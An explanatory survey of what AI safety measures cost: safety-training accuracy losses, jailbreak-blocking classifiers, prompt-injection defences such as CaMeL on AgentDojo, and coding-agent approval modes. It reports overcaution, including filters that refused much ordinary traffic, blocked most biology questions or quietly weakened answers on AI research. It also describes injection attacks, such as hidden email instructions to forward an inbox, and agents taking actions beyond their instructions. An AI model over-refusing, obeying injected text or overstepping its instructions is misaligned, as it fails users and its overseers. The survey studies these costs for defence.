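4. For each direction u from step 2, subtract ⟨g, u⟩u from g. The brackets mean that one multiplies matching entries and adds the results.
5. Take a small training step against what remains of g. Repeat steps 1 and 2 from time to time, since the gradients change as the model does.

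The method relies on the approximation that a small change Δ in the parameters changes the loss on a set of general examples by ⟨h, Δ⟩, where h is the gradient of that loss. The inner product is zero when Δ is perpendicular to h.

Suppose a model has only two parameters, its safety gradient is (3, 4) and the gradient for mathematics is (−2, 0). The perpendicular part of the safety gradient is (0, 4). With a step size of 0.1, the two methods compare like this:

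| | Ordinary safety step | OGPSA step |
|---|---|---|
| Change in parameters | (−0.3, −0.4) | (0, −0.4) |
| Change in mathematics loss | +0.6 | 0 |
| Change in safety loss | −2.5 | −1.6 |

The OGPSA step leaves mathematics unharmed but makes only 64% as much progress on safety. If the two gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions, the safety step would shrink to zero. The method also protects only the abilities that the general examples cover, and the approximation becomes less accurate over many steps.

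With two successive stages of safety training, OGPSA raised the average gain across the benchmarks from 34.0% to 42.7% for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and from 19.7% to 33.0% for a Llama model with 8 billion. This average combines safety and general ability, so it doesn't show how much general ability either model lost. Sun and colleagues say that interference between gradients is only one reason safety training reduces general ability, and that others include poor training data and badly calibrated refusals.

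*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar projection but applies it only when the safety and reasoning gradients conflict. In the example above, a safety gradient of (−3, 4) would also improve mathematics, and SAVeR² would keep that benefit, which OGPSA would remove. SAVeR² also rewards the model for assessing a request's safety in its reasoning, avoiding malicious content, giving an answer consistent with that assessment, and offering safe alternatives when it refuses. The paper reports better safety and fewer unnecessary refusals, with no loss of general reasoning, in tests on models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters.

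That last result could hide a loss from safety training, because SAVeR² trains the model on mathematics and coding at the same time. If the extra mathematics training alone would raise a score from 60 to 65, and the safety training takes away 4 points, the final score of 61 would look like a small gain over the original model. The fair comparison is with a model that received only the mathematics and coding training, which is how the researchers define the tax of a single training step.

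Other methods freeze the parameters that matter most for reasoning, or rewrite the safety examples to resemble the model's own output, as in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that earlier remedies had reduced the loss but not quite eliminated it.

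### Comparing models at the same level of safety

After DirectRefusal, 0.8% of the main model's answers were harmful, compared with 30.8% after SafeChain. SafeChain reduced accuracy less, but this doesn't prove that it is more efficient, because getting its share of harmful answers down to 0.8% might reduce accuracy by many more points. Canale proposes fixing a safety target before measuring how much capability a model loses in reaching it. One can also measure the data or computing needed to reach the target, or count the failures that a fixed search finds.

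Canale's framework describes each of these burdens as B = aN^α, where N is the model's size and a and α are constants to be measured. If α is below 1, the burden grows more slowly than the model. In an earlier study's data on small text classifiers, the computation needed to bring the attack success rate below 10% grew with an exponent of 0.60, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. In a pilot with Qwen models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the exponent was −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky stated dispositions. The result for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, was inconclusive.

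These exponents measure the effort of making models safer rather than the ability they lose, so they don't yet show whether that loss shrinks as models get larger. The effort also grew faster among the larger models in the pilot, with exponents rising towards 1, so extending the trend to still larger models is risky.

### Unequal costs across languages

Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, looked for losses that ordinary tests miss. They compared four open models of 27 billion to 72 billion parameters with copies altered to remove the tendency to refuse. They made the copies by erasing an internal direction associated with refusal, using the same kind of projection as OGPSA but applying it to the models' parameters.

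The researchers gave both versions harmless questions that sound dangerous, in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. Another model, GPT-5-mini, chose the more helpful answer in each pair. The safety cost for a language is the share of pairs in which GPT-5-mini preferred the version without refusals. Two equally helpful models would each win some comparisons, so the differences between languages are more informative than the shares themselves.

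Speakers of the other languages generally lost more of the models' usefulness than English speakers did, and many also received weaker protection against harmful answers. Chinese speakers got almost the same protection as English speakers, but most of the models lost more usefulness in Chinese. Qwen3-32B lost little usefulness in some languages only because its safety training had little effect in them.

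Refusals explained most of the performance loss on the hardest set of questions but little of it on the other two. Often both versions answered, but the safety-trained one gave less practical or less complete information. A developer who counted only refusals would miss this loss. Automated systems translated the questions and judged the answers, so their errors in particular languages could account for some of the differences.

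### Filters that read the conversation

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. The developers write a "constitution", a list of allowed and forbidden topics, and a language model generates examples of both to train the filters. One filter checks the user's request, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

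In more than 3,000 hours of attempts against the first prototype, nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that extracted detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product.

An improved version targeted requests about chemical weapons and used smaller models as filters. It cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and increased computing by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this increase was not statistically significant. In a public challenge, one team found a universal jailbreak within a week.

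The average increase was small partly because the filters covered a narrow topic. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well, the filters wrongly flagged about 1.74% of traffic. Even with the narrower rules, harmless questions about chemistry triggered the filters more often than other questions. A chemistry teacher could therefore face many more refusals than average.

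In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) made the filtering more efficient in three stages. They first replaced the two filters with one that reads the request and answer together, which makes coded language easier to recognise. Next, they added a filter that uses less computation to screen everything and pass only suspicious conversations to the stronger one. Finally, they replaced this screening filter with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the model already calculates while writing its answer.

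The savings come from running the compute-heavy filter on fewer conversations. If running it on every conversation takes 1 unit of compute, the lighter filter takes a third of a unit and sends about 10% of conversations on to the heavy one, for a total of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The probe takes almost no compute and sends on 5.5%, so the total is about 0.055, roughly an eighth as much. Newer models and more efficient software provided further savings.

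| System | Computing, relative to the first design | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for request and answer | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One filter reading both | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter, then strong filter | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then strong filter | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to computing and reduces refusals by 87%. The 87% comes from comparing the system's refusal rate of 0.05%, or only about one conversation in 2,000, with the 0.38 percentage points measured in 2025. Refusals fell by only about a third compared with the rebuilt version of the first design in the table, and the final system refuses slightly more than the one before it.

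The gain in safety is less certain than the saving in computing. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the first design's rate, they would have found about four, but if the attempts were independent, that rate would still give a 12% chance of finding one or none. Avoiding the filters also makes the model less useful to attackers. Two methods of disguising requests and answers lowered Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA from 74% to 49% with one method and 32% with the other.

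### When a filter blocks almost all of biology

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model, in June 2026 with much broader filters. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the filters initially blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to Claude Opus 5, an older and weaker model. Anthropic's tests had found that Fable 5 could significantly help someone trying to make a biological weapon. Users still received an answer, so the loss was the difference in quality between the two models, although some reported that sessions stopped mid-task.

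In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that separate allowed from restricted topics. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says this reduced switches to a weaker model by about 85%, with much of the benefit going to everyday health and educational questions. Such a large reduction suggests that many of the earlier switches were unnecessary. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios, in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), that users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these switches.

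Users could see when the biology filter had acted, but Fortune (2026) reported that a separate restriction, on help with AI research, made Fable 5's answers less effective without any notice to the user. Anthropic estimated that this restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Counting refusals or user complaints would not reliably reveal this kind of loss.

### How much of the loss is avoidable

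Much of the lost reasoning ability seems avoidable. The same model lost 31 points with one set of safety examples and 7 with another, and learning to refuse questions about nerve gas shouldn't in itself make a model worse at algebra. Strong reasoning and reliable refusals can also coexist. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), by Huawei researchers, compared 32 open models and found that the three safest were all reasoning models. Those models differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that reasoning made them safer.

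Developers can also intervene during pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, using invented accounts of AI systems behaving well for about 1% of the training text. On questions about behaviour such as deception and seeking power, the share of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%. Average performance on seven ability tests fell by at most 4 points. The questions concern a model's own conduct rather than dangerous requests, so the result may not apply to refusals.

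Some refusals of legitimate requests are harder to avoid. Making a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen it protects against, so a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker might send exactly the same question. A filter that checks only the text has to treat both requests the same way. Better training can correct mistakes about harmless questions, but to answer the researcher and refuse the attacker, the developer needs other information, such as who the user is. Removing the knowledge from the model, as Moonshot tried to do with hacking skills in Kimi K3.1 Pro, makes it unavailable to legitimate users as well as attackers.

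Most of the measured losses in reasoning were in open models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, often after brief training that no company would use for a finished product. Larger models may lose less, as Bai and colleagues found, and their developers can mix safety examples with far more general training. But a more capable model could also give an attacker more help, so its developer has a reason to block more questions. Fable 5 could therefore have lost very little reasoning ability to safety training and still have been less useful to a biologist than the weaker model that answered in its place.

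## Office assistants whose actions must obey data rules

An office assistant with access to email can't tell whether an instruction is harmful by checking only its text. "Forward the contract to Anna" is harmless if the assistant's owner wrote it, but may be theft if a stranger did. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that a language model will read, and the model follows them. For example, a spam email might tell an assistant to forward its owner's inbox to the sender.

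The attack works because the model receives the owner's request and the email as one stream of text. The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term, explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that nobody knows a reliable way to make a model obey one part of the text and treat the rest only as information. A filter can look for malicious instructions, but Willison considers even 99% detection inadequate because attackers can keep trying until an attack gets through.

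Data rules limit what an assistant may do with a piece of information based on where it came from. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, presented the best-known such system, CaMeL (CApabilities for MachinE Learning).

### How CaMeL sends Bob a document

CaMeL builds on the design Willison proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), in which a planning model can use tools such as email but never reads untrusted text, which is handled by a second model without tools.

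Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name.

1. The planning model, which sees only this request, writes a short program in a restricted version of Python:

```
notes = find_notes("last meeting")
address = ask_reader("Bob's email address", notes)
title = ask_reader("document Bob wants", notes)
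document = fetch_file(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software without any AI, runs the program line by line. It tags every value with its source and with who may read it.
3. To find the address and the title, the interpreter gives the notes to the reading model. The planning model never sees the answers.
4. The interpreter passes the tags on. Other people can edit the notes, so the address taken from them counts as untrusted.
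5. Before the email goes out, the interpreter checks a rule, for instance that the recipient must be someone the user already trusts. If Bob's address is on the user's list, the interpreter sends the email. If not, it asks the user.

An attacker who edits the notes cannot add a step to the program, because the planning model wrote the program before the notes were opened. The attacker can still make the reading model return a false address for Bob. The 2023 arrangement would then have sent the document to the attacker, but CaMeL's rule stops this. The attacker could also replace the document's title with the salary list's. A rule on who may read each file would stop this too, unless Bob is allowed to see salaries.

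The rule also interrupts the user when there is no attack. If the notes are genuine and Bob has a new address, the interpreter cannot verify the change, so the user still has to confirm the email.

### AgentDojo and CaMeL's results

Researchers usually test such systems on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated office tasks. Each environment pairs every user task with every attacker goal, and the attacker's text appears where the assistant will read it.

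| Environment | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Pairs | Example of a user task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 | Count today's appointments |
| Slack (office chat) | 21 | 5 | 105 | Invite Dora, whose address is on her website |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | Book the cheapest top-rated hotel in London |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | Pay the bill in a text file |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 | |

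Fixed code checks whether the assistant completed the task and whether the attacker succeeded, because the injected text could also mislead an AI judge. Later versions of the benchmark have more pairs.

In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) compared several defences for assistants based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They took CaMeL's figures from its published results and measured the other two assistants in the table themselves. The sanitizer is a simple filter that uses another language model to remove suspicious instructions from whatever the tools return.

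| Assistant | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0% |
| Sanitizer | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% |

CaMeL scores 29 points lower than the unprotected assistant when there are no attacks, but slightly higher under attack. Whether to use it therefore depends on how common and how harmful attacks are. If one task in 100 involves an attack, then over 100 tasks the unprotected assistant completes about 29 more than CaMeL and allows about 0.58 successful attacks on average. At that rate, CaMeL is the better choice if a successful attack is worse than about 50 unfinished tasks. An attack could plausibly be that harmful if the assistant can empty a bank account, but not if it can only book meeting rooms.

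CaMeL also uses more tokens, the small pieces of text that model providers charge for. Its developers report that the median task needs 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as it does without CaMeL.

The loss depends heavily on the planning model. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reprints CaMeL's results for two newer models. With OpenAI's o4-mini, CaMeL completed 62.5% of banking tasks, 68.6% of Slack tasks, 74.3% of travel tasks and 81.4% of workspace tasks, and one attack succeeded. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it completed only 1.4% of travel tasks. The design was the same for both, so much of the gap in travel tasks probably reflects how well each model wrote the programs.

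### What the rules alone cost

CaMeL restricts the assistant by separating the two models and by enforcing data rules. Switching off the rules while keeping the separation makes it possible to measure the rules' effect. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports this comparison for CaMeL on the banking tasks, and *SPA* (2026) reports it for another assistant that plans before it reads. *The LLMbda Calculus* also cites results for a system that checks the assistant's program against the rules before running it, from *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026).

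| System and tasks | Completed with rules off | Completed with rules on |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL with GPT-5.2, banking | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| CaMeL with MiMo-v2.5, banking | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| SPA, average of AgentDojo environments | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| Zhou and colleagues' system, Slack | 71.4% | 38.1% |

In all four comparisons, the rules reduced the number of completed tasks by a little under half. The banking suite has only 16 tasks, so each of its figures is uncertain by about 25 points either way, but a large loss is credible because three different systems had similar losses. These results do not support the claim in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) that CaMeL's task performance is comparable to that of unprotected assistants.

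Most of the lost tasks require the assistant to act on something it has read. To pay the bill in a text file, it must take the account number and the amount from the file, and anyone who can edit the file could have changed them. In the SPA test, rule checks stopped about 53% of runs, typically because the program used untrusted information in a sensitive action. According to Garby and colleagues, Zhou's team found that many of the Slack tasks involve "flows that no secure policy would admit". A better planning model would still fail these tasks, because the rule forbids what the user requested.

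The rules stopped few attacks beyond those already stopped by separating the two models. In Garby and colleagues' reruns, 5 of 622 completed attack runs succeeded with the rules off, and none of 588 with them on. In two thirds of the banking pairs, the attacker needs an action that would never appear in a program written for the user's task. For instance, a program that summarises recent payments has no step that sends money.

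The rules may prevent 1% or more of attacks in real use, because AgentDojo's standard attacks mostly try to give the assistant new orders, which the separation prevents. Someone who knew how CaMeL works would alter the account number on an invoice instead. Bhagwatkar and colleagues consider the benchmark's attacks too weak in general and developed stronger ones that adapt to the defence. The weakness of the standard attacks also makes the sanitizer's perfect score less impressive, since the sanitizer is a language model that an attacker can try to fool.

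The separation can also fail without the rules. When the user asked the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions exactly, the planning model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so the file's author could choose which tool the assistant used.

### Simpler restrictions

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that untrusted text must never be able to trigger a harmful action once an assistant has read it. The designs follow this principle to varying degrees.

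| Design | How it works | What the assistant gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Tasks in which one step depends on the result of another |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading anything untrusted | Changing the plan because of what it reads |
| Map-reduce | A model without tools reads each document separately and returns, say, yes or no | Details that do not fit the permitted answer |
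| Dual LLM | The planning and reading models are separate | Plans that depend on the content of a text |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program first, as in CaMeL | Reacting to situations the program does not cover |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's wording before the model writes its reply | Replies that depend on that wording |

Some of these designs barely reduce what a specialised assistant can do. A customer-service bot that only links customers to their last order or password settings already has a fixed list of actions, so the action-selector design does not restrict it further. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose assistants can offer reliable guarantees as long as they depend on current language models, so they recommend building narrower ones.

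Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is simpler still. Without human supervision, an agent may have at most two of three properties in one session: (A) it processes untrustworthy input, (B) it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and (C) it can change things or communicate with the outside world. An email assistant can meet the rule in three ways:

- Without A, it reads only emails from trusted senders, so it ignores new customers.
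- Without B, it has no access to the real inbox, which makes it useful for little besides testing.
- Without C, it drafts replies but needs a person's approval to send them to anyone outside a trusted list.

Sending Bob his document involves all three properties if colleagues can edit the notes, so the Rule of Two would require supervision or a restriction such as the trusted list. A developer can apply the rule without a special interpreter, but it covers a whole session, whereas CaMeL can treat each piece of data separately. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not suit some valuable uses, such as background work where a person's approval would be disruptive or ineffective. Meta gives no measurements of how much the rule reduces performance.

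### Whether newer systems cost less

Garby and colleagues built an assistant called RANDORI that can make exceptions to its data rules. The planning model may "endorse" a particular flow of data while it writes its program, before it reads anything untrusted. For example, if the user asks it to pay a bill from a file, it can approve using the account number in that file for that payment. The model first tests its program on invented data, so that it can correct mistakes without seeing real emails or files.

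With its rules on, RANDORI completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2 and 65% with MiMo-v2.5, compared with 37.5% for CaMeL with either model. Only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both on the same task, in which the user asked the assistant to make a payment according to a file whose contents the attacker had replaced. Without endorsement, the MiMo version completed 54% of the tasks and no attacks succeeded. RANDORI therefore recovers part of the lost performance by allowing a risk that CaMeL rules out. It also enforces only some of CaMeL's rules, so efficiency alone does not explain its improvement over CaMeL.

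Garby and colleagues also found gaps in how CaMeL tracks data. Suppose a program sets the public variable "rich" to true, then changes it to false only if a secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program leaves the variable unchanged, so CaMeL still treats it as public even though it now reveals that the balance is high. RANDORI's interpreter has a computer-checked proof that rules out this kind of leak, although endorsed data can still get past the checks.

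In TACIT, a system by Odersky and colleagues, the assistant writes its programs in Scala. Secret files arrive in a sealed wrapper, and the compiler rejects any program that could leak their contents. In tests with secret files and injected instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 99% of tasks with the wrapper and 83% without it. One possible reason is that the unprotected model sometimes stopped to warn the user when it noticed an attack. On a customer-service benchmark, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tools. On a programming benchmark, one model's score fell from 43.3% to 41.7% with TACIT.

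Those last two benchmarks mainly test whether writing Scala makes an assistant less capable, because their tasks don't involve protecting secrets. On AgentDojo, TACIT with o4-mini completed a smaller share of tasks than CaMeL had in each of the four environments, including 53% against 81% in workspace. TACIT's rules allow public text such as hotel reviews to reach the user, so an attacker's recommendation can reach the user too.

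*SecureClaw* (2026) reports that its system completed 59 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, while CaMeL, adapted to the same test, completed 29. But CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks, while SecureClaw let a small share through. Dividing the work among several agents can also reduce the performance loss. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that giving sensitive tools only to specific agents can help, because less of the system then handles untrusted data. But the number of connections to monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents. Ten agents that all communicate have 45 connections, compared with 10 for five agents.

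The loss is much larger when the assistant operates a computer through its screen, because the planning model must anticipate pop-ups, menus and failed clicks that it will never see. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to this work. The adapted system's programs contained about 41 tool calls on average, compared with 5 on AgentDojo. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without protection, the protected version solved 28% at the first attempt and 57% within five attempts, using 1.88 times as many tokens. These figures reflect only the separation of the models. Foerster and colleagues left out data rules because a click at some point on the screen could do anything from closing a window to deleting a file.

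Newer benchmarks may also reveal losses that AgentDojo misses. *StepGuard* (2026) describes one called AgentDyn, in which plans have to change during the task and text from third parties sometimes contains instructions that the assistant should follow. An assistant that commits to a plan in advance is at a disadvantage on such tasks.

### Who writes the rules

CaMeL's developers concede that people must write its rules and keep them up to date, and that frequent confirmation requests can tire users into approving everything. Willison worries that ordinary users might have to think about security policies, which he still finds hard after two decades in the field.

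In a company, specialists can do this work. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes security teams responsible for keeping agents within permitted bounds. Odersky and colleagues needed about 1,000 lines of code for the part of TACIT that all assistants share, and a few hundred more for each customer-service domain. But a company changes its views on who may see what more often than it changes the description of a tool. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) warn that a firm with hundreds of tools could end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. They suggest central, reusable rules with three levels of risk. The assistant could read a calendar after a basic check, but would need a quick confirmation to move a file on the basis of untrusted data and stricter approval to make a bank transfer. They have not tested this scheme on CaMeL.

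Rules that depend on the source of the data can also reduce the number of confirmations. If an assistant sends 40 emails a day and 36 go to known contacts, the user has to confirm four under CaMeL's rule in the example about Bob, compared with all 40 under a rule that every email needs approval. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports a loss of 8.6 percentage points in completed tasks when a simulated person approves actions that the rules would otherwise block for lack of consent. The loss could be larger with real users, who get tired and may take hours to reply.

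RANDORI avoids asking the user many of these questions by letting the planning model decide which data to trust, but the model might endorse too much data. Garby and colleagues suggest checking the model's programs for unnecessary endorsements before running them, but leave this for future work.

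## Coding agents that wait for human approval

Under CaMeL's rules, an office assistant interrupts its owner only when an action depends on untrusted data. Coding agents, by contrast, initially needed a person to approve nearly every action that could change something. Programmers have used agents more than anyone else, so they provide the best evidence on the drawbacks of requiring human approval. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examined how customers use the company's Claude models. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a command or opening a web page.

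People can check a coding agent's work at two points. The user can approve each action before the agent takes it, and a colleague can review the finished code before it becomes part of the product.

### How an agent asks for permission

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads a project's files, edits them and runs commands on the user's computer. In its manual mode, a request for permission works like this:

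1. The language model proposes an action, such as deleting a folder of old test results.
2. Ordinary software compares the action with the user's rules. One rule might forbid a command altogether, and another might allow it without a question.
3. If no rule applies and the action could change something, the software pauses the agent and shows the command to the user.
4. The user approves it, rejects it, or approves it and chooses not to be asked about similar commands again.

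A person's approval of a coding agent's request permits one real action, whereas the overseer's approval in MONA is a reward during training. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six settings, ranging from one where the agent asks about most actions to one where it asks about almost none.

| Mode | What the agent can do without asking | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Read the project's files | Sensitive work, unfamiliar code |
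| Accept edits | Also edit files and run common file commands | Code the user is reviewing as it changes |
| Plan | Read files, and run commands that an automatic check approves | Exploring a project before changing it |
| Auto | Everything that passes an automatic check | Long tasks |
| Don't ask | Read files and take actions the user approved in advance; the software refuses the rest | Unattended scripts |
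| Bypass permissions | Almost everything | Isolated machines only |

A rule that forbids a command works in all six modes. Plan mode also moves the user's decision earlier. Anthropic says the agent presents its whole plan, which the user can edit or approve before anything happens.

Another way to reduce the number of questions is a sandbox, a set of boundaries that the operating system enforces. The agent may change files only in certain folders and connect only to approved servers, and within those limits it doesn't have to ask. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reported that sandboxing had cut permission requests by 84% in the company's own use. Both boundaries are necessary because an agent with free access to the network could send the user's passwords to a stranger, and one with free access to the disk could change system files and escape the sandbox.

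A sandbox replaces human approval with limits on what the agent can act on. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs access to the wider network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation.

### What users do with the requests

In the same March article, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of permission requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company attributes this partly to approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because they get so many. A high approval rate doesn't prove fatigue, because if 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 97. But users do reject proposals when the question seems worth their time, and they turned down 39% of the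 plans the agent presented.

Many users also changed their settings to avoid requests for approval. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allowed some commands automatically. Some of these rules let the agent run any Python program, which lets it do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

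Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. The experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for beginners. A turn is the work the agent does between the user's instruction and its next stop. Anthropic interprets the change as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

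Watching an agent is a reasonable substitute for approving its actions if mistakes are slow or reversible. Most seem to be reversible, since only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's sample appeared impossible to undo. But at that rate, an agent that took 500 actions would take about four irreversible ones on average, and a person who notices a minute after the agent deletes a database is too late to prevent it.

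Anthropic's auto mode is meant to check each risky action before it runs, without asking a person. A second language model, the classifier, reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot sway it towards approval. If a user asks the agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of the code, and the agent prepares to delete branches from the shared server, the classifier should block the deletion because the user may have meant only the copies on one computer. The agent then looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software asks the user to step in.

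The classifier works in two stages. A quick first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions by Anthropic employees, and a second stage that reasons about the flagged actions reduced this to 0.4%. But the second stage also let through some actions it should have blocked, raising the share of missed cases from 6.6% to 17% on a set of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for most subscribers.

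### How review limits speed

The speed lost to human approval depends on how much of the work is review. Suppose a programming job takes 10 hours, including 2 hours of human review. Even if an agent did the other 8 hours of work instantly, the review would still take 2 hours, so the job could go at most five times faster.

Let r be the review time as a fraction of the original working time, and let the agent do everything else s times faster.

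1. The original time is 1, of which review takes r and other work takes 1 − r.
2. With the agent, the job takes r + (1 − r)/s.
3. The whole job therefore speeds up by a factor of 1 / (r + (1 − r)/s).
4. As s grows, (1 − r)/s approaches zero, so the factor approaches 1/r but never exceeds it.

Computer engineers know the same formula as Amdahl's law, which limits how much a program gains from running on many processors at once.

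| Review as a share of original time | Other work 2× faster | Other work 10× faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9× | 6.9× | 20× |
| 10% | 1.8× | 5.3× | 10× |
| 20% | 1.7× | 3.6× | 5× |
| 50% | 1.3× | 1.8× | 2× |

Running many agents at once does not raise the limit. A person who needs 2 hours to review a job can review 20 jobs in a 40-hour week, which is five times the four jobs they could have finished without agents.

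The limit assumes that each job needs as much review as before and that the number of reviewers grows no faster than the number of people whose output is compared. If agents' code takes 50% longer to review, r rises from 20% to 30% and the limit falls to 3.3. A company can raise the limit by assigning more reviewers, having people read faster, or letting some code through without human review. If people review only a share c of the jobs, the limit becomes 1/(c × r), so reviewing half of them doubles it.

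### A company that ordered a doubling

A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code that colleagues can review before merging it into the main version. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its developers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at this company from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 196,212 pull requests.

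The company reached its goal in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. The median request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so the increase did not come from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces. The company's total pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1, while the number of people reviewing them rose by a factor of only 1.5.

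| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per reviewer | 1 | about 2 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a human-written comment in the review | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

He and colleagues did not measure how much working time review took, so their study cannot confirm the 1/r formula. The formula allows a doubling as long as review takes less than half of the original time. But the data do show that human review did not keep pace. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the share with a commented review fell from 39% to 21%, so about 1.7 times as many received one as before. The number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, which leaves only about 10% more commented reviews per person. The typical reviewer commented on about three requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

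If reviewers had still commented on 39% of the work, without writing more comments than they did, the company's total output could have grown about 1.7-fold instead of 3.1-fold. The company avoided that limit by letting work skip human review, which is the same as lowering c.

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change, the most obvious measure of quality, fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Human reviewers may have caught few serious errors in the first place, automated reviewers may have caught them instead, or any damage may take longer to appear. He et al. note that counting reversals misses many defects, service failures and code that becomes hard to maintain, so they treat the result only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

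The remaining human reviews became a little slower. Pull requests with the company's AI-authorship label took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than unlabeled ones of similar size by the same developer. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, so He and colleagues suspect the delay came from a shortage of reviewers' time rather than worse code.

Only part of the doubling can be clearly attributed to AI. He and colleagues estimate that AI raised output by a factor of about 1.5, after comparing developers with their own earlier output and with coworkers in the same month. Output about tripled among the heaviest users and did not rise among the lightest, though productive developers may simply use AI more. The company also set no spending limits on the tools and had many new projects, where the gains were largest.

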